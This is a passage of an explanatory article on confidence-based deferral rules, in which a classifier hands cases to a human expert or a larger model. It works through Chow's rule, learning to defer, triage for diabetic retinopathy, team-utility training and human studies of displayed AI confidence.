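# Confidence-based deferral rules: when a classifier should hand a decision to an expert, and where the simple rules fail

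## What does it mean for a classifier to defer?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam for an email, or benign or malignant for a skin lesion. It normally answers for every input, even when its answer is little better than a guess. A classifier that can defer may instead pass the case to a person, a panel of people or a larger, more expensive model. Researchers call all of these the expert, regardless of how accurate they are. The hard part is choosing which cases to pass on. Most classifiers already estimate how likely their answer is to be right, and the simplest rules compare that estimate with a cutoff.

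A hospital with a model for reading chest X-rays could let it report some films on its own and send the rest to a radiologist. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) ask whether the United Kingdom could do this for normal films in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. Across the studies reviewed in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, the software could handle an average of 42.3% of films without a human. The figures range from 15.0% to 99.8%, mostly because some studies sampled the general population and others sampled patients who were more likely to be ill. One study of more than half a million real-world films found a figure of 54.8%.

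The review also reports sensitivity, the share of diseased films that a reader catches. The software averaged 97.8%, while radiologists ranged from 53.6% to 95.5%, depending heavily on their experience and on the disease. When expert accuracy varies that much, sending a doubtful film to an expert is not always safe, and much of the theory of deferral follows from this.

### The system loss

We write x for the film, y for the true diagnosis, h for the classifier and m for the expert's answer. The deferral rule r, which many papers call the rejector, returns 0 for a film if the classifier should answer and 1 if the expert should. The expert may know things that the classifier does not, such as the patient's history, but r has to work from x alone, before anyone consults the expert.

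The classifier's confidence is its estimated probability that its answer is right, usually the highest probability it gives to any category. A model that gives 0.83 to "fluid around the lungs" and 0.17 to "no fluid" answers "fluid" with confidence 0.83. The deferral rate is the share of films that go to the expert, and coverage is the share the classifier keeps.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, score the classifier and the expert as a single system. If every error counts as 1 and every consultation costs c, the system loss is

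L(h, r) = P(h(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 0) + P(m ≠ y and r(x) = 1) + c · P(r(x) = 1)

The first term is the classifier's errors on the films it keeps, the second is the expert's errors on the deferred films, and the third is the penalty for consulting the expert. Mozannar and Sontag treat this penalty as optional and allow it to vary from case to case; Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) write it as a separate term from the start in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. Suppose the model keeps 600 films out of 1,000 and misreads 18, while the radiologist reads the other 400 and misreads 32. The system has made 50 errors, so its accuracy is 95%. If each consultation counts as a hundredth of an error, the 400 consultations add the equivalent of 4 errors, and the loss is 54/1,000, or 0.054. The loss does not depend on what the model would have answered on the 400 deferred films.

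A hospital may find it hard to say how many misdiagnoses an hour of a radiologist's time is worth, but it is more likely to know how many films its radiologists can read in a day. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, therefore start with a limit on the deferral rate and minimise errors within it. They note that, under mild conditions, every such limit corresponds to some cost c that gives the same solution.

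Moving the limit from 0 to 1 traces a deferral curve, which plots system accuracy against deferral rate. (Jitkrittum and colleagues plot error instead, so their curves are upside down.) At the left end the classifier reads every film, and at the right end the expert does. Deferring films at random gives a straight line between the two ends, so a deferral rule improves on random deferral only where its curve rises above that line. If the curve peaks above both ends, the classifier and expert together are more accurate at that peak than either is alone.

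### Chow's rule

The theory dealt with classifiers that could decline to answer before it included an expert to take over. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, assuming that the statistics of the characters and the noise were known. In the simplest version, an error has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0, and declining to answer has a fixed loss c.

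For a given input, let p be the true probability of its most likely category. Answering has an expected cost of 1 − p and rejecting has a cost of c, so rejecting has the lower expected cost exactly when p < 1 − c. With a rejection cost of 0.1, the classifier should answer only when its confidence is at least 0.9, though at exactly 0.9 the two options cost the same. The decision on one input doesn't affect the cost of any other, so choosing the option with the lower expected cost each time also minimises the expected total.

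With two categories, the rule divides the probability scale into three zones. In the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the rejection cost c is 0.2, so the classifier answers "positive" when the probability of the positive category is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and rejects in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer because both are above 0.8. If c were above 0.5, the classifier would never reject, because the better of two guesses is right at least half the time.

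The result also holds without a fixed cost. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares the fixed-cost formulation with two others. One maximises coverage subject to a ceiling on the error rate among the answered cases; the other minimises that error rate subject to a floor on coverage. The paper proves that all three lead to the same strategy, which is to predict the most probable category (when all errors cost the same) and reject every input whose expected error exceeds some cutoff, randomising at the cutoff itself where needed. Only the way of finding the cutoff differs. Ranking inputs by expected error remains optimal for a mediocre classifier, provided that one uses the true chance that *its* answer is wrong.

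That condition is hard to meet in practice because a classifier only estimates the true probabilities, which nobody knows. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues observe in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) that a rejector built on a model's confidence depends heavily on the quality of the confidence measure.

### From a fixed price to a fallible expert

Chow's c stands for everything that happens after a rejection, and it is the same for every input. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected to this in *Predict Responsibly* and named the alternative "learning to defer". They argued that somebody usually still has to decide a rejected case, and that this person will be better at some cases than at others. They called ordinary rejection learning "inherently nonadaptive" because the model and the decision-maker act independently.

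One of their examples is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. A rule based on the model's uncertainty sends those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the system does better when the model answers despite its uncertainty. Conversely, where the doctor knows an illness well, the model should hand over cases even when it is only slightly unsure. Madras and colleagues extended the argument to fairness, using the example of a judge who receives risk scores in bail hearings. If the judge is inaccurate or biased about some group of defendants, passing on the uncertain cases from that group may harm those defendants, and a less biased model should pass on fewer of those cases.

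They also showed that rejection learning is the special case of deferral in which the expert is equally good on every case. Suppose the expert has the same expected loss α on every case and each consultation costs c. Every deferral then has a constant cost of α + c, so the problem becomes Chow's with α + c as the rejection cost. For example, if a radiologist misreads 8% of films of every kind and each consultation costs 0.02, the cutoff is again 0.9. The radiologists' sensitivity figures suggest that experts will rarely be equally good on every case.

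For an expert whose accuracy varies, Mozannar and Sontag derive the best possible rule in their Proposition 2. The argument again takes one input at a time. If the classifier keeps the film, the smallest error it can achieve is one minus the largest true class probability, and it achieves this by naming the most probable category. If the film goes to the expert, the error is the probability that the expert is wrong on films that look like this one. Choosing the smaller error gives

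defer when P(m = y | x) ≥ max over y′ of P(y′ | x)

The classifier should defer when the expert's chance of being right is at least the largest class probability. This is the Bayes-optimal rule, the best possible if the true probabilities were known. Ties go to the expert here, but leaving them to the classifier would not change the loss.

Adding a constant penalty c for deferring changes the rule only slightly. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that it is then optimal to defer when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the classifier's by more than c. They treat the classifier as already trained and fixed, so its chance of being right is the probability that the answer it actually gives is correct, which may be lower than the largest class probability.

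P(m = y | x) is the expert's success rate over all the cases that look the same to the classifier, not how sure the expert feels about any one of them. A radiologist with access to earlier scans may be certain about one patient and baffled by the next, but if the two films look alike to the classifier, the rule can use only the average success rate. The expert also doesn't have to be good in absolute terms. If the model's best answer for a film has a probability of 0.55, a radiologist who is right 60% of the time is the better choice, as long as the penalty for asking is less than 0.05.

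Four related problems share this mathematics. In rejection, the classifier may decline to answer for a fixed penalty, and the problem does not include what happens next. Selective classification replaces the penalty with a limit on coverage or on the error rate, again without an expert. To save computation, a cascade arranges models from least to most computationally demanding, and each model either answers or passes the input on. Deferral includes the expert's own errors in the loss. Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that a cascade of two models is formally a case of deferral, with the second model as the expert. The terminology is not settled. For example, Soen and colleagues use "Chow's rule" for the formula that includes an expert.

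### The threshold rule and the comparison rule

Both formulas use true probabilities, which a working system has to estimate. With estimates, Chow's formula becomes the threshold rule, which defers when the classifier's confidence is below a fixed cutoff. Mozannar and Sontag's formula becomes the comparison rule, which defers when the expert's estimated chance of being right exceeds the classifier's confidence, by a margin of c if asking has a cost.

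The two rules can make opposite choices. Suppose the model reads film A with confidence 0.70 and film B with confidence 0.92, and these figures match its actual accuracy on such films. The radiologist is right on 60% of films like A and 97% of films like B. A threshold rule with a cutoff of 0.9 defers A and keeps B, for an expected accuracy of (0.60 + 0.92) / 2, or 76%. The comparison rule keeps A and defers B, for an expected accuracy of 83.5%. No confidence cutoff can produce that choice, because any cutoff high enough to defer B also defers A. If each consultation carried a penalty of 0.1, the gain of 0.05 from deferring B would be too small to justify it, and the model should read both films.

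This is why, with unlimited data and no restriction on the functions it may learn, the comparison rule approaches the Bayes-optimal system as its two estimates approach the truth. The threshold rule generally does not, because more data about the classifier's mistakes provides no information about the radiologist's.

The threshold rule needs very little. It works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, and only one number has to be chosen, the cutoff. If the hospital knows its costs, Chow's formula gives the cutoff. If it knows its radiologists' capacity, it can sort a batch of films by confidence and set the cutoff so that the right share falls below it, which doesn't require diagnoses for those films. Madras and colleagues describe a version with two cutoffs on the output of an existing two-category model, which defers when the score falls between them, so the deferral zone can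 be off-centre. The hospital needs a validation set with the expert's decisions only if it wants to tune the cutoffs for the accuracy of the whole system.

Before it can be used, the comparison rule needs a set of films, each with the true diagnosis and the expert's reading. In the usual procedure, which Mozannar and Sontag describe, one model learns to predict the diagnosis, a second learns to predict whether the expert's reading matches the true diagnosis, and the rule compares their confidence scores. Replacing the second model with the expert's overall accuracy would give every film the same figure, turning the comparison rule back into a threshold rule with its cutoff at that figure. In a cascade, the expert is itself a model that outputs probabilities, but reading its confidence directly means running this compute-heavy model on every input, which, as Jitkrittum and colleagues note,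 defeats the purpose.

The true diagnosis must also come from somewhere other than the expert under study, or the expert will be right by construction. This is awkward in radiology. CheXpert, for example, a public collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays, takes most of its labels from an automatic reading of the radiologists' own reports. Mozannar and Sontag tested both rules on it with a simulated radiologist, who was right with one fixed probability on films showing support devices and with an equal or lower one on the rest. They reasoned that a patient with such devices may have a medical history that a real radiologist would know. For the threshold rule, they ranked the films by one minus the model's confidence. For the comparison rule, they ranked them by the radiologist's estimated accuracy minus the model's confidence. Deferring the films at the top of a list, down to any chosen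 depth, gives one point on that rule's deferral curve.

Collecting decisions from the person who will receive the deferred cases may be impractical. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people instead, arguing that decision-makers tend to have similar tendencies. A comparison rule built this way estimates the accuracy of a typical radiologist, so it will misroute films to the extent that the radiologist on duty differs from the typical one.

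## How does triage by estimated error work?

The comparison rule grew out of a larger problem that Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) posed in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*. If a model reads half of a hospital's images, the doctors have twice as much time for each of the others. Triage, as Raghu and colleagues use the term, therefore means choosing both which cases the model decides alone and how much human effort each remaining case gets.

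### Dividing the images and the doctors' time

Suppose a hospital has N images, and that the set S goes to the model and the set T to the doctors. Write g(x) for the model's error on image x, and f(x, k) for the doctors' error on it after k units of effort. A unit could be a stretch of one doctor's time, but in the experiment it is one doctor's grade. If the hospital can afford B grades in total, the problem is to

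minimise Σ g(x) over S + Σ f(x, kₓ) over T, subject to Σ kₓ over T ≤ B

Full automation puts every image in S, and a hospital without a model has every image in T. That hospital can still choose to get second opinions only on the hard images.

An exact solution would require knowing how much each extra doctor reduces the error on every image. Raghu and colleagues simplify the problem by spreading the grades evenly. With N images and a budget of B grades, if the model takes a share α of the images, each of the others gets k = B / ((1 − α)N) grades. With 1,000 images, a budget of 1,000 grades and half of the images automated, the other 500 get two grades each. When the grades don't divide evenly, the images that the triage ranks as hardest get one extra grade. If the model takes 400 images, for example, the hardest 400 of the remaining 600 get two grades each and the other 200 get one.

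The hospital still has to choose which images the model takes. If the model took all of them, the total error would be the sum of g(x) over all N images. Handing the set T to the doctors changes that total by the sum, over T, of

τ(x) = f(x, k) − g(x)

This is the triage score, human error minus model error. For a given α, the total is lowest when T contains the images with the lowest scores, so the procedure ranks the images by τ and gives the top αN to the model. An image that doctors misread 10% of the time and the model 2% of the time has a score of 0.08 and ranks high. An image that doctors misread 5% of the time and the model 30% of the time has a score of −0.25 and goes to the doctors. Raghu and colleagues repeat the ranking for different values of α and look for the lowest total.

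The score depends on k, and therefore on α. Suppose each doctor misreads an image 20% of the time and the model misreads it 15% of the time. With one grade, τ is 0.05, which favours the model. With three grades and independent errors, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, so τ falls to −0.046, which favours the doctors.

### Estimating the two errors

Raghu and colleagues tested the method on diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the retina. Doctors grade photographs of the back of the eye from 1 (no disease) to 5, and a patient with a grade of 3 or more needs a referral to a specialist. The model, a neural network, estimates the probability of each grade. Adding its probabilities for grades 3 to 5 gives m(x), the estimated probability that the patient needs a referral. (Mozannar and Sontag use m for the expert's answer.) The model refers every patient whose m(x) reaches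 a cutoff, which the researchers set so that the model refers as many patients as the doctors do.

Their simplest triage score is m(1 − m), computed directly from the model's output. It is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability m, so it peaks at 0.25 when m is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when m is 0.1 or 0.9. The model keeps the images with the lowest scores. With two possible answers, this score ranks images by certainty in the same order as the larger of the two probabilities, so it is equivalent to the threshold rule and contains no information about the doctors. It can also miss the model's borderline cases, because the score peaks at 0.5 while the model changes its answer at the referral cutoff. If that cutoff were 0.3, an image with m = 0.31 would only just lead to a referral, yet it would count as less uncertain than an image with m = 0.5.

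The second score is closer to τ. The researchers train one small network to predict the doctors' error and another to predict the model's, then subtract the second prediction from the first. Both networks work from the large network's internal summary of the image. Neither can learn from known errors, because the training images typically have only one to three doctors' grades and no authoritative diagnosis. The labels record disagreement instead:

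- For the doctor network, the researchers take images with at least two grades and split the grades into two equal groups. An image gets the label 1 if the two groups reach different referral decisions, and 0 if they agree.
- For the model network, the label records whether the model's referral decision differs from the one that the doctors' average grade implies.

Disagreement between doctors is a reasonable stand-in for error, since one of two doctors who give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question must be wrong, but it misses cases where both make the same mistake. If each doctor independently misreads an image with probability e, two doctors disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). This is 18% whether e is 10% or 90%, so the disagreement rate doesn't distinguish an image that nearly every doctor misreads from one that nearly every doctor reads correctly.

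The subtraction repairs some of this. Suppose the model misreads the image with probability g, independently of the doctors. It then disagrees with a single doctor with probability e(1 − g) + g(1 − e), and the difference between the two disagreement rates works out as

2e(1 − e) − [e(1 − g) + g(1 − e)] = (e − g)(1 − 2e)

The true difference in error is e − g. If doctors are right more than half the time, the proxy has the correct sign, but it shrinks towards zero as e approaches one half, which can change the order of the images. When doctors are usually wrong, the sign flips. For example, if doctors misread an image 70% of the time and the model misreads it 20% of the time, the true difference is 0.5 in the model's favour, but the proxy is −0.2, so the image goes to the doctors. This calculation is simpler than the experiment, where some labels combine several grades, but it shows which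 images are likely to be triaged badly.

Another weakness is that the doctor network makes only one prediction per image, so the learned score is the same whether two doctors or five will read the image, although τ would change.

A classifier's probabilities can be used to estimate how often doctors will disagree, with a wider spread over the grades implying more disagreement. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this method overestimates disagreement when doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose a group of patients have photographs that look alike, but half have a medical history that leads every doctor to refer them and half have one that leads no doctor to do so. A perfect classifier gives each answer 50%, which implies that two doctors would disagree half the time. But two doctors looking at the same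 patient would never disagree, and a separate network trained on disagreement labels could learn this.

The 2018 paper also tested how well such networks predict actual error. On images with an authoritative diagnosis, the best disagreement network had an AUC of 81.0% for identifying cases where the doctors' majority grade was wrong, compared with 79.0% for the best score computed from a classifier's output. (AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrongly graded case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correctly graded one, so guessing gives 50%.) The separate network's advantage is small, and its predictions are far from perfect.

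### The retinopathy results

Each test photograph had many individual grades and one adjudicated grade, which the researchers treated as the truth. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) describe the adjudication in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three retina specialists graded each image independently, then discussed the images they disagreed on until they reached consensus.

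By this standard, the doctors had an error rate of about 5.5%. Full automation reduced it to 4%, and what Raghu and colleagues call "optimal triage" reduced it to roughly 3.5%. Triage could improve on full automation because, on about 5% of the images, the doctors were less likely than the model to be wrong.

To make that comparison image by image, the researchers measured the doctors' error as the share of individual grades on the wrong side of the referral threshold. For the model, they ran 2,000 trials. In each trial, they drew one doctor's grade at random for every image, counted the referrals, and assigned the model the same number of referrals, starting with the patients with the highest m(x). The model's error on each image was the share of trials in which its decision was wrong. They avoided using m(x) itself as a probability of error because the outputs of deep networks are often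 badly calibrated.

Raghu and colleagues give the 3.5% error rate only in their introduction, without saying which triage score or budget produced it. They tested budgets of one, two and three grades per image. Besides the free score and the learned score, they tried an "ideal" ranking by the true difference in error, which they calculated from the adjudicated grades. They also write in the introduction that triage probably has more to offer than these gains, which fits the learned score better than the ideal one. That is weak evidence, so the 3.5% is not safe to quote as the error rate of a rule that a hospital could use.

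All three rankings beat both full automation and an even spread of doctors over all the images, for some α between 0 and 1. The learned score did better than the free one, and the ideal ranking did significantly better than the learned one. The free score beat both baselines even though it doesn't take into account the doctors, whose accuracy varied from image to image.

The gains are small in absolute terms. The validation set that Krause and colleagues describe had 1,813 gradable images, so half a percentage point is about nine images. Raghu and colleagues also found the best α using results on the test images, whereas a hospital would have to choose it beforehand.

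They then gave the model images in order, starting with those each score ranked as safest for it, and measured how many it could take before its first error. It reached 35% of the dataset with the free score and 44% with the learned one, averaged over three training runs. This matters when a hospital considers a model's errors worse than a doctor's. If each model error counts λ times as much, the doctors have the lower weighted error rate on average once λ exceeds 5.5/4, or about 1.4. Even then, the hospital has no reason to withhold images on which the model makes no errors.

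A classifier that makes no errors in a sample can still make errors on new cases. In a set of 1,813 images, 35% is about 635, and a run of 635 correct answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.5% at the 95% confidence level. That bound is optimistic because the researchers found where the run ended by checking the answers.

Results on a second dataset were similar but weaker. It had no adjudicated grades, so Raghu and colleagues used half of each image's grades to define the truth and the other half as the doctors' readings. Triage again beat both baselines, and doctors did better than the model on around 10% of the images. But the learned score lost its advantage in finding zero-error images. In one of the three training runs, it ranked two misread images among the safest, which cut the zero-error share from 24% to 10%. Since doctors' grades also defined the truth here,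 any mistake that most doctors shared would have counted as a correct answer.

### Extra doctors and the ideal ranking

Part of the gain comes from putting more doctors on each remaining image. If the model takes two-thirds of the images, the original budget of one grade per image pays for three grades on each of the rest. If doctors each misread 10% of those images and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong on only 2.8%. The hospital would get this benefit even if it picked the images at random. Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that both the extra grades and the choice of images contribute, but their two baselines cannot separate these effects. That would take a comparison with a random split that had the same number of grades per image.

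With exactly two grades per image, the benefit is less straightforward. In the main experiment, a patient is referred only if more than half of the grades call for it, so a split vote means no referral. Suppose each doctor is wrong 20% of the time. Adding a second doctor raises the chance of missing a patient who needs a referral from 20% to 36%, and lowers the chance of referring a patient who doesn't need one from 20% to 4%. The overall error rate falls only because most patients don't need a referral. The general conclusions were the same with lower voting thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4, under which a split vote does lead to a referral.

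Krause and colleagues provide some evidence of how much extra readers help. Individually, their three specialists caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that needed a referral, while their majority vote caught 88.1%. The specialists caught the remaining 11.9% only when they discussed the images. Because these specialists also set the adjudicated grades, they may agree with those grades more than an outsider would. Extra votes cannot correct a mistake that most of the panel makes, and image artefacts such as dust spots on the lens repeatedly caused the same kinds of disagreement.

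A different problem with the ideal ranking is that it may be impossible for any usable rule to match. For example, a model might be unable to distinguish between 100 photographs and recommend no referral for any of them, although 10 of the patients need one. A rule that works from the photographs has to treat all 100 alike, while the ideal ranking can send just those 10 to the doctors because it uses the adjudicated grades. Raghu and colleagues present the gap between the learned and ideal rankings as a reason to build better error predictors, but even the best possible predictor based on the photographs would close only part of it.

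*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves that, for any fixed model and any cap on deferrals, the best attainable rule is again the comparison rule with a margin. The margin is zero if the cap leaves room for every case on which the expert is better, and otherwise just high enough to keep deferrals within the cap. This supports ranking cases by the difference in error. But the theorem assumes that the true expected losses are known, and Okati and colleagues class the method of Raghu and colleagues among heuristics without theoretical guarantees. The theorem also leaves out the reallocation of effort, because it assumes that experts who receive fewer cases don't become more accurate on them.

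### From triage score to baseline

Mozannar and Sontag simplified the method into a baseline they call "Confidence". It uses one expert who gives one answer per case, with no budget and no extra doctors. The expert's error on a case is then fixed, and the method reduces to the comparison rule, which decides each case separately by the sign of the triage score.

The baseline also changed the training labels. Its second model learns whether the expert's answer matches the true label, whereas the original doctor network learned whether doctors disagreed with one another. Mozannar and Sontag call the baseline consistent, meaning that the comparison rule's guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited data, but they object that its classifier cannot adapt to the expert. The original method lacks this guarantee because, with disagreement labels, its score would have the wrong sign on images that most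 doctors misread, even with unlimited data.

Later papers often attribute the simplified version to Raghu and colleagues. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024), for example, lists it as "Compare Confidence" and credits them with training a model to predict whether the human expert is correct. That description fits the baseline better than it fits the retinopathy study.

One of the baselines that Soen and colleagues test is closer to the original score. It trains a single model to predict the difference in accuracy between the classifier and the expert directly. Each training example has the value −1 if only the expert is right, 1 if only the classifier is right, and 0 otherwise. Ranking the cases by the predicted difference restores the limit on deferrals, but each deferred case still gets one answer from one expert. Benchmarks of either baseline therefore leave out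 any gain a hospital could get from having its doctors spend the time they save on harder images.

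## What happens when people follow a confidence threshold?

Raghu and colleagues' triage assigns each image to a reader before anyone has read it. In many workplaces, a classifier instead recommends an answer on every case, and a person decides whether to use it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) study this arrangement in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* The person sees the classifier's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the case alone.

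Here the classifier answers every time, and the person decides when to rely on it. Bansal and colleagues treat the confidence threshold as an assumption about how a rational user would behave, not as an algorithm, and propose training the classifier to suit such a user.

### The cutoff for a rational user

In their model, a correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs β, which is at least 1. Solving a case takes effort worth λ, whether or not the person gets it right, while accepting takes none. This gives four payoffs:

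| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

The model assumes that the person has the same probability a of being right on every case they solve. It also assumes that they believe the displayed confidence p is the true chance that the recommendation is right, and that they choose the option with the higher expected payoff. Accepting is worth p − β(1 − p) on average, and solving is worth a − β(1 − a) − λ. Adding β to both and dividing by 1 + β shows that the person should accept when

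p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

The right-hand side is the cutoff, which the paper calls c. (It is a level of confidence, unlike the consultation cost c in the system loss.)

For a person who never makes a mistake (a = 1), with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the cutoff is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. At that confidence, accepting the answer and checking it are both worth 0.5, so even this person accepts answers that have a 25% chance of being wrong. If the penalty for a mistake were 5 instead of 1, the cutoff would rise to about 0.92. If the penalty stayed at 1 but the person were right only 80% of the time, the cutoff would fall to 0.55.

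Madras and colleagues showed that deferring to an expert who is equally good on every case reduces to Chow's rule. Here the penalty for consulting the expert is λ/(1 + β), because a wrong decision leaves the team 1 + β worse off than a correct one.

### Why a less accurate model can be the better teammate

The person ignores the recommendation when the classifier's confidence is below the cutoff, so the classifier's answers can change the team's expected payoff only when confidence is above it. In the example, the expected payoff below the cutoff is 0.5 per case.

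Suppose two classifiers each handle 1,000 cases, and their confidence matches their accuracy. The first has confidence 0.95 on 500 cases and 0.74 on the other 500, so it is right 84.5% of the time. The second has confidence 0.95 on 700 cases and guesses between two answers on the other 300, so it is right 81.5% of the time. With the first, the person accepts 500 answers worth 0.9 each and solves 500 cases worth 0.5 each, for a total of 700. With the second, the total is 700 × 0.9 + 300 × 0.5 = 780. The total is lower with the first classifier because its extra accuracy is all on cases where the person doesn't use its answer.

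Standard training doesn't take this into account. It usually minimises log-loss, which increases as the classifier gives less probability to the true answer. Raising that probability from 0.55 to 0.70 reduces the loss, even though the person would solve the case either way.

The conflict arises because a real classifier can only learn certain patterns. A linear classifier, for example, has to separate two categories with a straight boundary. In the paper's illustration, tilting the boundary misclassifies one cluster of points but moves another, correctly classified cluster out of the uncertain zone. A classifier that output the true probabilities would be both the most accurate and the best teammate for this rational user.

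### Training for the team

Bansal and colleagues replaced log-loss with the negative of the team's expected utility. When the person accepts the classifier's answer, the utility is (1 + β)q − β, where q is the probability the classifier gave to the true answer. When the person solves the case themselves, the utility is their expected payoff.

Training adjusts a classifier in small steps, using the gradient to find the direction that reduces the loss. Below the cutoff, the gradient is zero because expected utility is constant. Randomly initialised classifiers were uncertain about most cases, so the loss stayed where it started. The researchers avoided this problem by starting from a classifier they had already trained with log-loss.

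The experiments used two synthetic datasets, Scenario1 and Moons, and four real ones. German and Fico concern credit risk, Recidivism concerns reoffending, and MIMIC concerns deaths in hospital. A linear model (logistic regression) and a small neural network with two hidden layers were trained on each dataset, and the results were averaged over 50 splits into training and test data. The main experiments used a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so a person working alone would score 0.5 per case.

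Besides expected utility, they measured empirical utility, which adds up the actual payoffs from the table of four. The linear models changed as follows when the researchers retrained them for the team:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected utility | Empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fico | 0.729 → 0.482 | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| German | 0.754 → 0.739 | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
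| MIMIC | 0.881 → 0.877 | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Recidivism | 0.669 → 0.499 | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Moons | 0.885 → 0.865 | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
| Scenario1 | 0.858 → 0.693 | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |

(For Scenario1, the paper's text gives a final expected utility of 0.606, which doesn't match its own results table.)

Across both kinds of model, expected utility rose in ten of the twelve comparisons. The other two were on the German dataset, where it didn't change for the linear model and fell by 0.027 for the neural network. Accuracy fell in eleven of the twelve. On Scenario1 and MIMIC, the retrained linear models made more high-confidence predictions and were less accurate on uncertain cases, as the theory suggests.

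After retraining, empirical utility fell on all four real datasets, for both kinds of model. It rose only for the two Scenario1 models and the neural network on Moons. On Fico, the retrained linear model was always uncertain, so the person solved everything and earned 0.5. Bansal and colleagues suggest this may be sensible, because the original model's expected utility was 0.487, less than the person could earn alone. But the original model's empirical utility was 0.575, so it was helping, and retraining removed that benefit.

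The researchers call this a loss-metric mismatch, a known problem in which improving the quantity used for training doesn't improve the quantity used for evaluation. To check whether the training procedure was getting stuck, they cut the datasets down to two features each and searched exhaustively for the best linear classifier. Maximising expected utility still lowered empirical utility on five of the six datasets. Searching directly for the classifier with the highest empirical utility improved it on four, but the gains on the real datasets were tiny (0.005 on MIMIC and 0.007 on Recidivism). On Fico and German, empirical utility was slightly worse on the test data, which the researchers attributed to overfitting.

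One possible cause is that expected utility can reward overconfidence, although Bansal and colleagues write that it encourages calibrated confidence. Suppose a classifier has confidence 0.9 on a group of cases and is right on 90% of them. With β = 1, the expected utility of each accepted answer is 2q − 1, where q is the probability the classifier gives to the true label. This is 0.8 when the answer is right and −0.8 when it is wrong, so the average is 0.64, but the team's actual average utility is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the classifier's confidence rose to 1 on all these cases, expected utility would rise to 0.8 even though every decision stayed the same.

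Expected utility also undervalues cases just above the cutoff. If a classifier has confidence 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, accepting its answers earns 0.6 per case, more than the 0.5 a person earns by solving them. Expected utility values these cases at only 0.36, so training can increase it by pushing them below the cutoff, where the gradient is zero. The results on Fico and Recidivism fit this explanation.

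The researchers also varied the person's accuracy and the penalty for mistakes, but reported only the effect on expected utility. Retraining the linear model on Fico raised expected utility by 0.133 when the person was 80% accurate and by 0.013 when the person was perfect. Higher penalties usually reduced the gain. It fell from 0.066 to zero on MIMIC as the penalty β rose from 1 to 5, but it grew on German.

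### Do people take displayed confidence at face value?

No people took part in these experiments, and the paper describes studies with human subjects as an important next step. Later studies have tested the paper's assumptions about the user.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people tried to say which city a photograph showed, with help from an AI. The AI was 70% accurate for every group, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed that its confidence didn't match its accuracy. The average adoption rate for the AI's advice was 40% when it understated its confidence, 57% when its confidence was accurate and 70% when it overstated it. People therefore responded to the number much as the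 model assumes. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence was accurate, but by only about 7 in the other two groups.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants about any miscalibration in the AI and gave them feedback on each practice task. About three-quarters then recognised the miscalibration, but overall their results did not significantly improve. A rational user who knew that the AI was overconfident would mentally lower its scores and keep using them. Participants with the overconfident AI followed less wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice.

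Accurate confidence scores do not always lead to the best decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people would use an AI's advice, then altered the confidence it displayed to improve people's final decisions. Displaying more confidence than the AI had improved performance across four tasks, possibly because people gave the advice too little weight and the exaggeration compensated.

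People may also pay little attention to confidence when they have other information. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments for *AI, Take the Wheel*. Experienced players gave an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates and then chose a final answer, while an observer coded the reasons players gave in discussion. When players revised their answers, they cited agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0% and confidence scores in only 2.2%. They may have used the scores without mentioning them, but they had good reason to be wary, because decisions based on confidence were right only 52.3% of the time. Different people had built the AIs, so a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. In another part of the game, where AIs could answer without permission, one answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer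 was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

### A cutoff that moves from case to case

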